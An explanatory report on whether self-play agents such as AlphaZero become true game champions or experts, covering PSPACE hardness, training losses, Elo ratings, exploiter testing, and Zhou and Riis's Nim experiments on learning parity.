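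Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, explain why games fit PSPACE so well. A player can win if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. Deciding whether logical formulas with this alternating form are true is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem. Reisch's main step was to prove that Hex is PSPACE-complete on planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. One player tries to link two marked points by claiming the points between them, and the other tries to stop this. Carboni and Muscillo (2026), in *One Hex reduction to rule them all*, note that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every unclaimed point has at most three neighbours.

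With a fast expert, anyone could quickly find out who wins from a given position by letting the expert play both sides. So if the hardest problems in PSPACE have no fast methods, there is no fast expert for Hex on boards of every size.

Reisch's theorem doesn't rule out a fast champion. The hard positions are partly filled boards, and Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, point out that a player might win from the empty board while avoiding them. But nobody has found a fast winning strategy that works on every board size, so it remains unknown whether one exists. The theorem also doesn't settle how hard any single board is, because a board of fixed size, such as 11 × 11, has finitely many positions, and a big enough table would cover them all.

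### Easy and hard champions

Even a champion's first move can be hard to find, as Bodwin and Grossman proved for a family of poset games. In a poset game, players take turns removing pieces, and taking one piece may also remove certain others. Whoever has no piece left to take loses. They start with any such game and add one extra piece that disappears along with whatever a player takes. By the strategy-stealing argument used for Chomp, the first player can win the enlarged game. Taking only the extra piece leaves the opponent to move first in the original game, so this opening wins exactly when the first player would lose the original game, and then it is the only winning opening. Anyone who could always find a winning opening could therefore decide who wins the original game, and Daniel Grier had already proved that deciding the winner of a poset game is PSPACE-complete.

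This proof covers a wider family of games than Chomp, so it doesn't show that Chomp itself is hard. Ordinary Chomp and Hex have only one starting position for each board size. Other problems can't be encoded in that position, so the usual methods of proving hardness are little help.

Copying can make the champion's task easy while the expert's stays hard. *Hanf numbers for poset games* (2025) describes a version of Chomp played on two copies of the same set of pieces, joined only at a poisoned piece. The second player wins by repeating each of the opponent's moves in the other copy. The L in square Chomp is a small example, except that the first player does the copying after the opening move. But an expert must also play correctly once one copy has been used up, and the game that remains is an ordinary poset game. *The Two-Level Poset Game is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) proves that deciding the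 winner of a poset game is PSPACE-complete even when the pieces lie in only two layers. A champion at the doubled version of such a game only has to copy, but a fast method for expert play in all of these doubled games would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

A champion's strategy can also be short even when it has to handle many positions. In Cram, players take turns placing dominoes on a grid, and whoever can't place one loses. Demaine and Hearn give the winning strategy for the second player when both sides of the grid are even: place each domino where the opponent's last one would land if the grid were turned 180 degrees about its centre. This rule is enough even on a large grid, where the opponent can produce an enormous number of positions. The number of positions a champion may meet therefore doesn't always measure how much the champion has to learn.

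### When a champion has to be an expert

Zhou and Riis suggest that in some games a champion must also be an expert, because the winning player can't restrict the opponent enough to keep the game within familiar positions. They find this plausible but leave the proof to future research.

A player can be a champion without being an expert if they can win while avoiding the positions they have not mastered. Suppose the first player names a colour, red or blue, the opponent picks one of three cards of that colour, and the first player must call "heads" or "tails". The rules list the correct call for each of the six cards, and a correct call wins. An expert must know all six calls, but a champion can always name red and learn only three. If the opponent chooses the colour as well as the card, with the correct calls unchanged, a champion must know all six, so every champion is an expert.

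The gap can also come from the player's own mistakes. Suppose the first version also had a thousand green cards. If the first player names green, the opponent may either claim an immediate win or carelessly pick a green card. A champion never names green and so needs none of the thousand green calls, but an expert needs them all. The Nim board with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1 works in much the same way.

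These examples suggest an exact condition for games without draws that the player can win from the start. A position is critical if it is the player's turn and some moves keep a win while others lose it. In every other position where the player moves, all moves are equally good. A champion must be an expert exactly when the opponent can lead play to every critical position, whichever winning strategy the player uses.

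To prove this, suppose first that the opponent can always reach every critical position. A champion must then play all of them correctly, since the opponent could otherwise go to one the champion gets wrong and win from there. Now suppose that some champion's strategy never leads to a particular critical position. If we replace the champion's move in that position with a losing one, no game played from the start changes, so the altered player is still a champion but not an expert.

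Two-row Chomp meets the condition. The lost positions are those where the lower row is exactly one square shorter than the upper. Every other position has exactly one winning move, the one that creates this difference, so all champions who move first play alike. As with the 10 × 10 count, readers can check this calculation themselves.

The opponent can force such a champion to face an upper row of k squares and a lower row of b, where b is at least two less than k. If the upper row is longer than k, the opponent first cuts it to k, which leaves two rows of k. The champion takes the last square of the lower row, and the opponent then cuts that row to b. Positions with two equal rows are also easy to force, because the opponent only has to cut the upper row to the right length.

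A 2 × 10 bar has 65 positions with some chocolate left. Ten are lost for the player to move, so any move will do in them, and the opponent can make the champion face any of the other 55. Every champion who moves first on this bar is therefore an expert, as Zhou and Riis expected of some games. Among bars with at least two rows and two columns, the 3 × 3 bar is the smallest on which a champion who moves first need not be an expert. The player to move can win from 14 of its positions, but the opponent can make such a champion face only seven of them.

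### Starting from a loss or a draw

A player who starts from a lost position, such as the second player on the Nim board with one heap of 2, needs no skill to be a champion. The second player in Chomp could eat the poisoned square at the first opportunity and still be a champion.

In a drawn game, a champion must avoid losing, but that can take very little knowledge. Consider noughts and crosses on a 5 × 5 board, where a player needs five in a row to win. The second player can memorise this grid:

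| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | centre | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

Each number appears twice. When the opponent takes a numbered cell, the second player takes the other cell with that number. If the opponent takes the centre, or the matching cell is already full, the second player may go anywhere. Every row, column and long diagonal contains both cells of some pair, and the opponent never gets both, so they can't complete a line. Bodwin and Grossman explain that strategy stealing rules out a forced win for the second player in games of this type. The game is therefore a draw, and a second player who follows the twelve pairs is a champion.

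This champion never wins a game. Suppose the opponent starts in the centre and the second player uses the free move to take the second cell of the top row. If the opponent then takes the two bottom corners and the middle of the bottom row, the pairs give the second player both top corners and the middle of the top row. The second player now has every cell of the top row except the fourth. If the opponent next takes the first cell of the second row, a champion following the rule answers in the fourth row, while an expert would complete the top row and win.

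The condition for won games therefore isn't enough to make a champion an expert when the opening position is a draw. Even if the opponent can lead the champion to every position, the champion may turn wins into draws and still guarantee at least a draw from the opening.

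## What does self-play train, and what do match results measure?

People worked out the strategies for square Chomp and 5 × 5 noughts and crosses by reasoning from the rules. An AlphaZero-style agent learns only from its own games, so its skill depends on which positions come up in those games and how training uses them.

### One training cycle

Each self-play game begins from the normal starting position. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations before each move. The agent then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of simulations that tried it. The game's result, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training program stores each position from the game with two targets. The move target, π, is the share of simulations that went to each legal move. The value target is z from the point of view of the player to move.

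For a stored position, let q(m) be the policy network's probability for move m, and let v be the value network's estimate. Training adjusts the networks' parameters θ to reduce a loss. In the notation used here, the loss that Silver and colleagues chose is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_m \pi(m)\log q(m)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the value estimate is far from the game's result. The second is large when the policy network gives little probability to moves the search favoured. The third penalises large parameters, and the constant c sets how strongly.

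Suppose the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on one move, 150 on a second and 50 on a third, so that π is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. If the policy network gave these moves 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second term is about 0.85. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would be about 0.70, its minimum for this target. If the value estimate was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

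Neither target comes from perfect play, but training still improves the agent because the search usually finds better moves than the policy network would choose alone. Learning to copy the search's moves improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, tested each new network before adopting it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reports that each new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. This test selected directly for match strength against one opponent. AlphaZero omitted this test and always used the latest network.

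### Common positions count for more

AlphaGo Zero's training drew its examples uniformly from all the positions in the most recent 500,000 games. A position that arose in a thousand of those games was therefore a thousand times as likely to be drawn as one that arose in a single game. Let w(p) be the share of stored positions that are p, and let l_p(θ) be the average of the first two terms of the loss at p. Training then reduces

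$$L(\theta)=\sum_p w(p)\,l_p(\theta)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

A position that never arises has w(p) = 0, so it contributes nothing, however badly the networks evaluate it. Training will usually make an adjustment that improves play in a common position and worsens it in a rare one.

The weights shrink quickly on the Nim board with one heap of 2 and 100 singles. Suppose a trained agent knows the winning moves but, because of randomness in its play, takes a single instead on one turn in a hundred. Both players make this mistake, leaving the 2-heap with 98 singles, in one game in 10,000. The 2-heap remains with 95 singles in one game in ten billion, and ten billion games is over 200 times as many as AlphaZero played to learn chess.

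These positions are much more common at the start of training, when the agent plays almost at random. But the results of those early games are poor evidence of who should have won, and later games replace them in storage.

People and agents can also differ in what they often play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues observed in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that in shogi, AlphaZero frequently chose one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other. AlphaZero left the second opening on the first move, so positions from it had little weight in its training.

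### Noise and random early moves

Two sources of randomness keep the agent from playing the same game over and over. The first is noise at the root of the search, which is the position where the agent has to move. AlphaGo Zero replaced a quarter of the policy network's probability with random numbers that add up to one:

$$P(m)=0.75\,q(m)+0.25\,\eta(m).$$

The noise η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, set so that most of the weight usually falls on a few moves. In a position with 35 legal moves, the noise contributes an average of 0.25/35, or about 0.7 percentage points, to each move's probability. This can lead the search to examine moves to which the policy network gave a low probability, but the search can still reject them.

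AlphaGo Zero also chose some of its self-play moves at random. For the first 30 moves of a game, the probability of playing a move was proportional to the number of simulations that started with it. After that, the program always played the move with the most simulations. If 8 of 800 simulations start with a bad move early in the game, the program plays it 1% of the time and learns something about the position that follows.

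Both kinds of randomness make the agent play worse, and the value network then learns to predict the results of this weaker play, as Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Designers therefore keep the randomness small and confine most of it to the opening. Games that always begin from the starting position also often end before the agent has explored much of what could happen later. Trudeau and Bowling propose starting some training games from other positions.

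### A tiny share of the positions

AlphaZero trained on each game for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, some of them repeats. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives Go about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. The chess and shogi figures below are commonly quoted rough estimates.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in the 2017 experiment | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
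| Positions used in training | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Approximate number of possible positions | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | 10¹⁷⁰ |

Even Connect Four has 4.5 trillion reachable positions, about 1,600 times as many as AlphaZero used in training for any of these games.

Despite these numbers, AlphaZero could still play well in positions it never saw, because a network can generalise. Someone who works out the nim-sum from a few hundred positions can play all the others correctly. But training computes the loss only on positions from self-play, so a rule that works there and fails elsewhere gets the same loss as a rule that works everywhere.

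### Wrong labels

Zhou and Riis point out that self-play labels every position in a won game as winning for the winner, including any that the winner would have lost against perfect play. The value target for a position can therefore be wrong even when the game followed the rules.

In a game of Nim that starts from heaps of 2, 1 and 1, the first player mistakenly removes a 1-heap, leaving 2, 1. The second player could win by taking one counter from the 2-heap, but takes both. The first player then takes the last counter and wins. Training therefore labels 2, 1 as a loss for the player to move, although its true value is a win. The labels for the other two positions, 2, 1, 1 and the final 1, happen to be right.

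Training on the same position many times can correct some of these errors. The value estimate that minimises the squared error is the average of the labels, so if 80% of games from a won position end in a win and 20% in a loss, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is below the true value of 1 but still favours the right player. A position that arises only once has a single label, which in this example would be wrong one time in five.

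More self-play games don't help when the agent keeps missing the winning move in a position. Most of that position's training labels are then wrong, so the value network learns to treat it as lost. The search then tends to avoid the position, so the agent has even fewer chances to find the win. In Connect Four, researchers can count such errors because a solver gives the true values.

The labels within a game are also not independent. An 80-move game provides 80 move targets but only one result. Trudeau and Bowling give this as a reason the value network learns slowly.

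Time-saving rules add further errors. AlphaGo Zero resigned games that it evaluated as clearly lost, using a threshold set to keep the share it could still have won below 5%. It played a tenth of its games to the end to check this. In the other games, when it resigned, the rest of the game was missing from the training data. AlphaZero's developers stopped very long chess and shogi games and scored them as draws, whoever was winning.

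Some games tolerate wrong labels better than others. Zhou and Riis report from earlier experiments that a modest rate of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing when it is learning whether a moderately long string contains an odd or even number of ones. Nim depends on this kind of calculation.

### Habits that work only on familiar paths

An agent's own consistent play can make a faulty rule look correct, which is worse than lacking practice in unusual positions. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this effect policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. A policy is an agent's whole way of choosing actions.

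The demonstration used a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, and must then walk to the goal of the same colour. It gets +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. It can see its position at every step and remember what it saw earlier.

A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and a different path after a purple one. Once it is on the green path, it needs only its location to know where to go, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

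Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then tested them with ice in the middle, which made them slip from one path to the other. The agents' average reward dropped because they could no longer choose the correct goal, even though the ice only pushed them onto routes that were already possible in the original maze.

A Markov summary of a situation keeps enough information to predict the rewards and what happens next, whatever the agent does. A π-Markov summary has to do this only in situations that arise under one policy, π. Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov summary never needs more information than a Markov one and sometimes needs less. In the maze, a Markov summary must include both the signal and the location, but under the best policy the location is enough after the first step.

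The champion who memorises "take both" on the 2-heap Nim board relies on the same kind of shortcut.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested for such failures in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* They let one trained agent control a simulated body for a while, then handed control to another agent trained separately for the same task. With a humanoid body, an agent that failed about 4% of ordinary tests failed in about 80% of the situations it took over. Suau and colleagues suggest why this can happen. When an agent always moves in the same way, its posture indicates how far it has got, so it may learn to rely on posture. That cue becomes unreliable when the body has been moving in another agent's style.

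*Breaking Habits* (2025) lists Lan and colleagues' work among five studies with evidence of policy confounding. This evidence applies only partly to board games. The maze agents acted without a tree search, while an AlphaZero-style agent can look ahead and correct a poor initial estimate. Its opponent's choices and its own random moves also expose it to more varied situations than a fixed path through a maze would. Whether these differences are enough to prevent policy confounding depends on the game and the search budget.

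### How errors affect the score

Because the value of a position changes only when somebody makes a mistake, we can write the agent's average result as the value of the starting position, minus what its own errors cost, plus what its opponent's errors give back. Let u(p) again be the value of a position for the agent, whoever's turn it is. In a single game, the result equals u(p₀) plus all the changes in u along the way. Averaging over many games against the same opponent gives

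$$E[z]=u(p_0)-\sum_{p\in A} d(p)\,e(p)+\sum_{p\in B} d(p)\,g(p).$$

Here A is the set of positions where the agent moves, and B is the set where the opponent moves. For each position p, d(p) is the average number of times p arises per game, e(p) is the average value the agent's move loses there, and g(p) is the average value the opponent's move gives away. The formula is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved for reinforcement learning in 2002.

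An expert must have zero error, e(p) = 0, in every reachable position p. The average match result depends only on d(p), the frequency with which p arises, multiplied by e(p). If a position never arises in the matches, an agent that would turn a win into a loss there, an error of e(p) = 2, gets the same score as if it would play the position correctly.

d(p) also depends on the opponent. A match uses the values that the chosen opponents produce, but a champion's guarantee must also hold against an opponent who makes no mistakes and steers directly toward the agent's worst positions.

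When an agent plays itself, one side's loss is the other's gain, so its average result across both sides is always zero. Researchers therefore can't tell from this average whether the agent is making mistakes, and they need other opponents to measure its progress.

### Elo ratings

Researchers usually summarise results against other opponents as Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

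$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%.

Elo ratings can predict match results well. Silver and colleagues rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had also learned from human games, at 4,858. The Elo formula predicts a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero. In a separate 100-game match with more thinking time, AlphaGo Zero won 89 games.

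A program's rating depends on which opponents are in the rating pool. AlphaGo Zero's ratings took into account AlphaGo's results against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between versions of the program would have been unrealistically high. Ratings also depend on search. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 3,055 when it played its highest-probability move without looking ahead.

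A rare error hardly affects a rating. Suppose two players are equal except that one of them has a blind spot, which turns a win into a loss in one game in a million. Its average score falls by 0.000001. Near a score of 50%, each rating point is worth ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144, so the cost in rating is

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.00144}\approx 0.0007\text{ points.}$$

If the game would otherwise have been even, the drop in average score is half that. In the rating system that Zhou and Riis used for Nim, a win over an equally rated player raises the winner's rating by 8 or 16 points. Detecting a difference of one in a million in the average score would take about 250 billion games.

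Suppose another player knows about the blind spot and can force it in every game. That player always beats the agent, although the agent's rating is almost the same as it would be without the flaw. A high rating therefore doesn't establish that an agent is a champion, let alone an expert. The rating formula gives each player a single number, so it can't represent an opponent who beats one strong player every time but loses to weaker ones.

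### What AlphaZero's matches showed

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Zero in Go. Each program had one minute per move in 2017, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move in the 2018 evaluation.

| | 2017, 100 games each | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% |
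| Go, against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% |

The chess scores correspond to leads of about 100 rating points in 2017 and 52 in 2018. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, critics objected to the playing conditions of the first match, and AlphaZero may have had better hardware. The second match gave both programs more time and changed the hardware. Silver and colleagues caution that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess, so a small rating gap can represent a larger difference in skill than the same gap would in Go.

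The losses tell us more about champion play than the wins. In 2017 AlphaZero lost some games with each colour in both shogi and Go. A starting position can't be lost for both sides, so in both shogi and Go AlphaZero must have lost with a colour that could have at least drawn. It was therefore not a champion at either game with that amount of search. If chess is a draw, as most people believe, the six losses in 2018 show the same for chess.

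The matches from the twelve popular human openings, on which Silver and colleagues based their "wide spectrum" claim, rule out one explanation of AlphaZero's success, that it won only by steering every game into a few favourite openings. In *AlphaZero*, an announcement on DeepMind's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) say they ran the opening matches in the 2018 evaluation "to verify the robustness" of the program.

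AlphaZero had discovered each of the twelve chess openings used to test it and had played them frequently during training, so the test positions came from a part of the game that counted heavily in the training loss. After the opening, AlphaZero chose its own moves and could steer towards positions it played well. Even if an error that occurs in one game in a million had been as likely as usual to appear in these matches, 1,200 games would have had only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

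The 2018 evaluation included a harder test, in which AlphaZero played Stockfish from openings selected by the organisers of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs. Many of these openings gave one side an advantage, according to both programs' evaluations, and both programs lost more games as a result. AlphaZero still won the match convincingly. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves.

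Together, these matches support the claim that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish across the openings that serious players use. They are weak evidence about its play in other positions, because an agent could have produced the same scores whether it made many errors in strange positions or none.

### Training an opponent to find the errors

Researchers can also use exploitability, the measure from poker, to test whether an agent for another game is a champion. It compares the value of the starting position with the agent's average result against the opponent that does best against it, called a best response:

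$$\text{exploitability}=u(p_0)-\min_{\text{opponents}}E[z].$$

Timbers and colleagues average this number over the two seats. The seats' starting values are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and researchers can calculate the average without solving the game.

Finding the best response to an agent in a game as large as Go would mean going through an impossible number of positions, so Timbers and colleagues trained an approximate one. They kept the agent fixed and trained another program, an AlphaZero-style exploiter, to beat it. The exploiter could use the agent's policy during its search to predict the agent's replies. If the exploiter wins from a starting position that the agent should not lose, the agent isn't a champion. The agent may still not be a champion if the exploiter fails, because a better exploiter might succeed.

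In small games, the researchers could check the method against exact answers. In Leduc poker, a simplified version of poker with very few cards, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and found that a best response would win even more from it than from a player who acted at random. Their exploiter won 93% of what a best response would win. A nearly perfect equilibrium player also beat the agent, but won only 30% of that amount. An agent can therefore lose only moderately to a nearly perfect player and still have enormous weaknesses.

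Exploitability is a crude measure in chess and Go, because a player with a single flaw that an opponent can always force is as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs to learn to exploit the player before it starts to win.

They applied the method to their own versions of AlphaZero, trained from scratch. In chess, the exploiter beat an early version of the agent, after 50,000 training steps. It never won a game against versions with 100,000 steps or more, so it had no successes to learn from. Yet the chess agent was still far from perfect. It could beat Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, at the fifth skill level but no higher, so it had weaknesses that the trained exploiter had missed.

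The Go agent was stronger, winning every test game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go, even without search. The exploiter still learned to beat it at every search budget tested, although learning took much longer at larger budgets.

The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, then both players passed and the game ended. The agent had predicted a win with high confidence, but it lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones, which could not avoid capture, and given the game to the agent. The exploit is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary Go than later attacks on KataGo, a much stronger program, but the agent still failed under the rules it had trained on.

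The agent's policy network gave passing a very low probability, so until the end of the game the search hardly explored the positions after a pass. When it did, the value network estimated a certain win. Enough simulations revealed that passing was bad, in one case lowering the estimate from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that the agent chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that the agent had seen boards like this only at the very beginning of self-play and had since forgotten that they were lost.

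## What do agents get wrong in small games where every position can be checked?

An exploiter trained against an agent can miss some of the agent's errors, as happened with the weak chess agent. In a small game, researchers can instead compare the agent's choices with those of an exact solver, position by position.

### Nim with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on three Nim boards. The smallest has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The next adds a heap of 11, and the largest also has a heap of 13.

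The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of earlier symbols. The input had a 1 for each counter still on the table, a 0 for each counter taken, and a −1 between heaps. A single layer of 128 units fed both the policy and value outputs. The agent's search budget was about two simulations per legal opening move.

Zhou and Riis tracked Elo ratings against earlier versions and also compared the networks' outputs with the nim-sum. The policy network counted as right about a position if the move it rated most probable was a winning one. The value network counted as right if its estimate was positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. They checked the value network on every position with five heaps and on 10,000 random positions on the larger boards.

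| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Legal opening moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the value network | 90% | just over 60% | about 50% |
| Share of positions that the player to move can win | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

The Elo rating rose quickly on five heaps, more slowly on six, and levelled off on seven after about 420 rounds of training. The policy network was much more accurate than random choice on five heaps, but hardly better on seven.

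The last row of the table is a new calculation that affects how to read the row above it. On five heaps, a position is lost only if the fourth heap equals the nim-sum of the other four. This can happen whenever the fifth heap holds 7 counters or fewer, so 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost. A network that always answered "win" would score 90%, the same as the trained one, so 90% accuracy alone is not evidence that the trained network had learned to tell won positions from lost ones.

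On the larger boards, always answering "win" would be correct for over 92% of positions in a representative sample. Zhou and Riis compare their seven-heap result with random guessing, but describe the sample only as random. If the sample was representative, the trained networks did far worse than they would have by always answering "win". If it instead had equal numbers of winning and losing positions, the seven-heap network did no better than random guessing.

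### A winning move that four million simulations missed

Zhou and Riis also examined single positions. From the five-heap start, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, because this leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose nim-sum is zero. The policy network gave this move a probability of 97.9%.

Suppose the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7. The second player then faces 1, 3, 5, 5, 9:

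| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| Nim-sum | 1011 |

Only the heap of 9 has a one in the leftmost column, so the winning move must reduce that heap. Changing the digits in the first, third and fourth columns turns 1001 into 0010, or 2, so the player must take exactly 7 counters.

The policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. This move loses because it leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1, and the opponent can then take the heap of 3 to leave two matching pairs. The value network correctly rated the move as bad, at −0.99, but the search still failed to find the right move, which was to take seven. That move had received one visit after 64 simulations, still only one after 65,536, and about nine after 4,194,304.

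The search ran over 1,000 times as many simulations as there are positions in the entire game. A program that worked backwards from the empty table would have solved the game almost at once. The search explored the winning move too little because the policy network gave it a probability of less than 0.2%. The value network probably gave an inaccurate evaluation of the resulting position as well, since all the other moves lose and one favorable evaluation should have made the search explore the winning move more.

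The agent is therefore not an expert on this board, even with four million simulations. It might still be a champion when it moves first, because this position can't arise if it opens by taking the whole heap of 9. A complete test would take little compute, since at most 384 positions remain after that opening. Zhou and Riis did not report such a test.

On six heaps, the agent found a winning opening but had trouble with the position 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10, where the only winning move is to take all ten counters from the last heap. The policy network ranked four losing moves above it and gave the first a probability of 47.4%. The value network also rated one of those losing moves, taking nine counters, at +0.62. The winning move had received three visits after 1,024 simulations, but its share of visits rose to 53.7% after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after four million. With the 60 simulations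 used in training, the agent would probably get this position wrong, but the same networks get it right with a much longer search.

More search didn't help at the start of seven-heap Nim. The nim-sum is 15, so the player to move can win by taking three counters from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11, or eleven from the heap of 13. The policy network rated all legal moves about equally, and the value network put every resulting position near zero. After four million simulations, the winning moves in the heaps of 11 and 13 had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, compared with about 2% each if the visits had been spread evenly over the 49 legal moves.

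Zhou and Riis report that the search identified none of the winning moves. Their list of those moves wrongly includes taking seven counters from the heap of 9, which loses. By the nim-sum, the winning move from that heap is to take three. If this is only a misprint, the agent missed all three winning openings and so was not a champion, although its rating had risen for hundreds of rounds.

The earlier versions the agent played against probably hadn't learned a winning opening either, so it could gain rating points just by improving late in the game, where the search can reach the end. The training losses also fell on all three boards, which shows that the networks were fitting the search results and game outcomes better, but not that those targets were correct.

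### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

Each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning it shows whether a count is odd or even. The lowest digit is 1 when the total number of counters is odd, so on the seven-heap board it depends on all 49 symbols that stand for counters. For the higher digits, the network must also convert each heap's size from a row of ones to binary.

Changing any one symbol changes the parity, so if we cover one symbol in a random string, the others give no hint of the parity. Zhou and Riis contrast this with chess and Go, where part of the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. Someone who sees half a chessboard with an extra white queen on it can guess that White is winning, and will usually be right.

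This matters because a neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces its average error. A chess network that has learned only to count pieces predicts results better than chance, and training can build on that. Parity has no such intermediate stage. On random strings of 49 symbols, a rule that correctly counts 48 of them and ignores the last is right exactly half the time, the same as a rule that ignores the whole string.

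Zhou and Riis cite researchers who built networks, with weights set by hand, that compute parity perfectly. In principle, an LSTM needs only a memory that switches between "odd" and "even" at every 1. But reaching such a solution by training is hard, because a small memory error anywhere in a long string can make the answer wrong. A theoretical analysis by Michael Hahn suggests that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail at parity when the string is long enough. PonderNet, a network that adjusts how long it computes, reached nearly perfect accuracy but could not handle strings longer than those it was trained on.

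The argument applies less directly to judging who is winning at Nim. The player to move is losing only when every binary digit of the nim-sum is zero, so a single heap is sometimes enough to show that they are winning. On the five-heap board, the player to move can always win if the last heap holds 8 or 9 counters, because no other heap is large enough to have a one in the eights column. Choosing the right move is harder because it requires the whole nim-sum.

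### Two controlled experiments

Zhou and Riis tested whether the neural network or the self-play training was at fault by replacing the network with two tables on the five-heap board. One table stored the move probabilities for each position, and the other stored its value. Each time the agent visited a position, training moved that position's entries part of the way towards the new targets. A table stores every position separately, so parity causes no difficulty, but training on one position does not change the entries for any other.

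After 500 rounds, the tables were right in about 80% of positions, for both moves and values. Their moves were about twice as accurate as the policy network's. Everything else stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the network made choosing moves harder on this board.

The tables give no such evidence about values. Zhou and Riis describe the table's accuracy as close to the network's, which was slightly higher at 90%. The table's remaining errors can't come from a network, so something else in the training must cause some of the errors. Rarely visited positions and wrong labels are the obvious possible causes.

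The other experiment used the same network but changed the rules. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no counters left to take lost. The best strategy was to take one counter at a time to make the supply last, which didn't require computing parity. The policy network learned this strategy within ten rounds.

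The new rules also made the game easier in other ways. The first player starts with 15 counters against 10 and can win after taking up to five of them, so 11 of the 15 legal opening moves win. In ordinary Nim on the same board, only one of the 25 opening moves wins. Taking one counter also works in every position. Zhou and Riis illustrate the agent's skill with a position in which both players have eight counters. The player to move loses against perfect play, so by this report's definition every move is optimal and the position doesn't test the agent's skill. A fairer comparison would use a game with as few winning moves as ordinary Nim but no parity.

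Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they tried only one kind of network, an LSTM. It treats the heaps as an ordered list, although their order makes no difference in Nim, and a design that ignored order might learn faster. Adding layers usually made the results worse and changing other settings helped little, but they didn't search the settings exhaustively. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in self-play, while Zhou and Riis used at most 100. The four million simulations in the worked positions don't show whether longer searches during training would have helped, because the networks had already learned from much shorter ones by then.

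These experiments show that one reasonable version of AlphaZero fails at seven-heap Nim and that parity is a likely cause. Zhou and Riis go further in their conclusion, describing a vicious cycle that "makes true expert-level mastery impossible". Their tests could not establish that, and elsewhere they say that proving impossibility was not their main aim. Queen Mary University of London's announcement is more cautious, saying that pattern recognition from raw positions may not be enough on its own. The input also matters. A network given only the current board tends to stay near chance, while one also given the previous board can learn a local rule, according to *NIM*, a Queen Mary page about Riis's later work.

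Zhou and Riis expect the same difficulty in other impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. Every position in such a game has a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. The player to move loses exactly when the position's Grundy number is 0. If people play several impartial games side by side, the nim-sum of the Grundy numbers determines who wins. But a single impartial game may have a winning rule that doesn't involve parity, as two-row Chomp does.

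### Connect Four and Chomp

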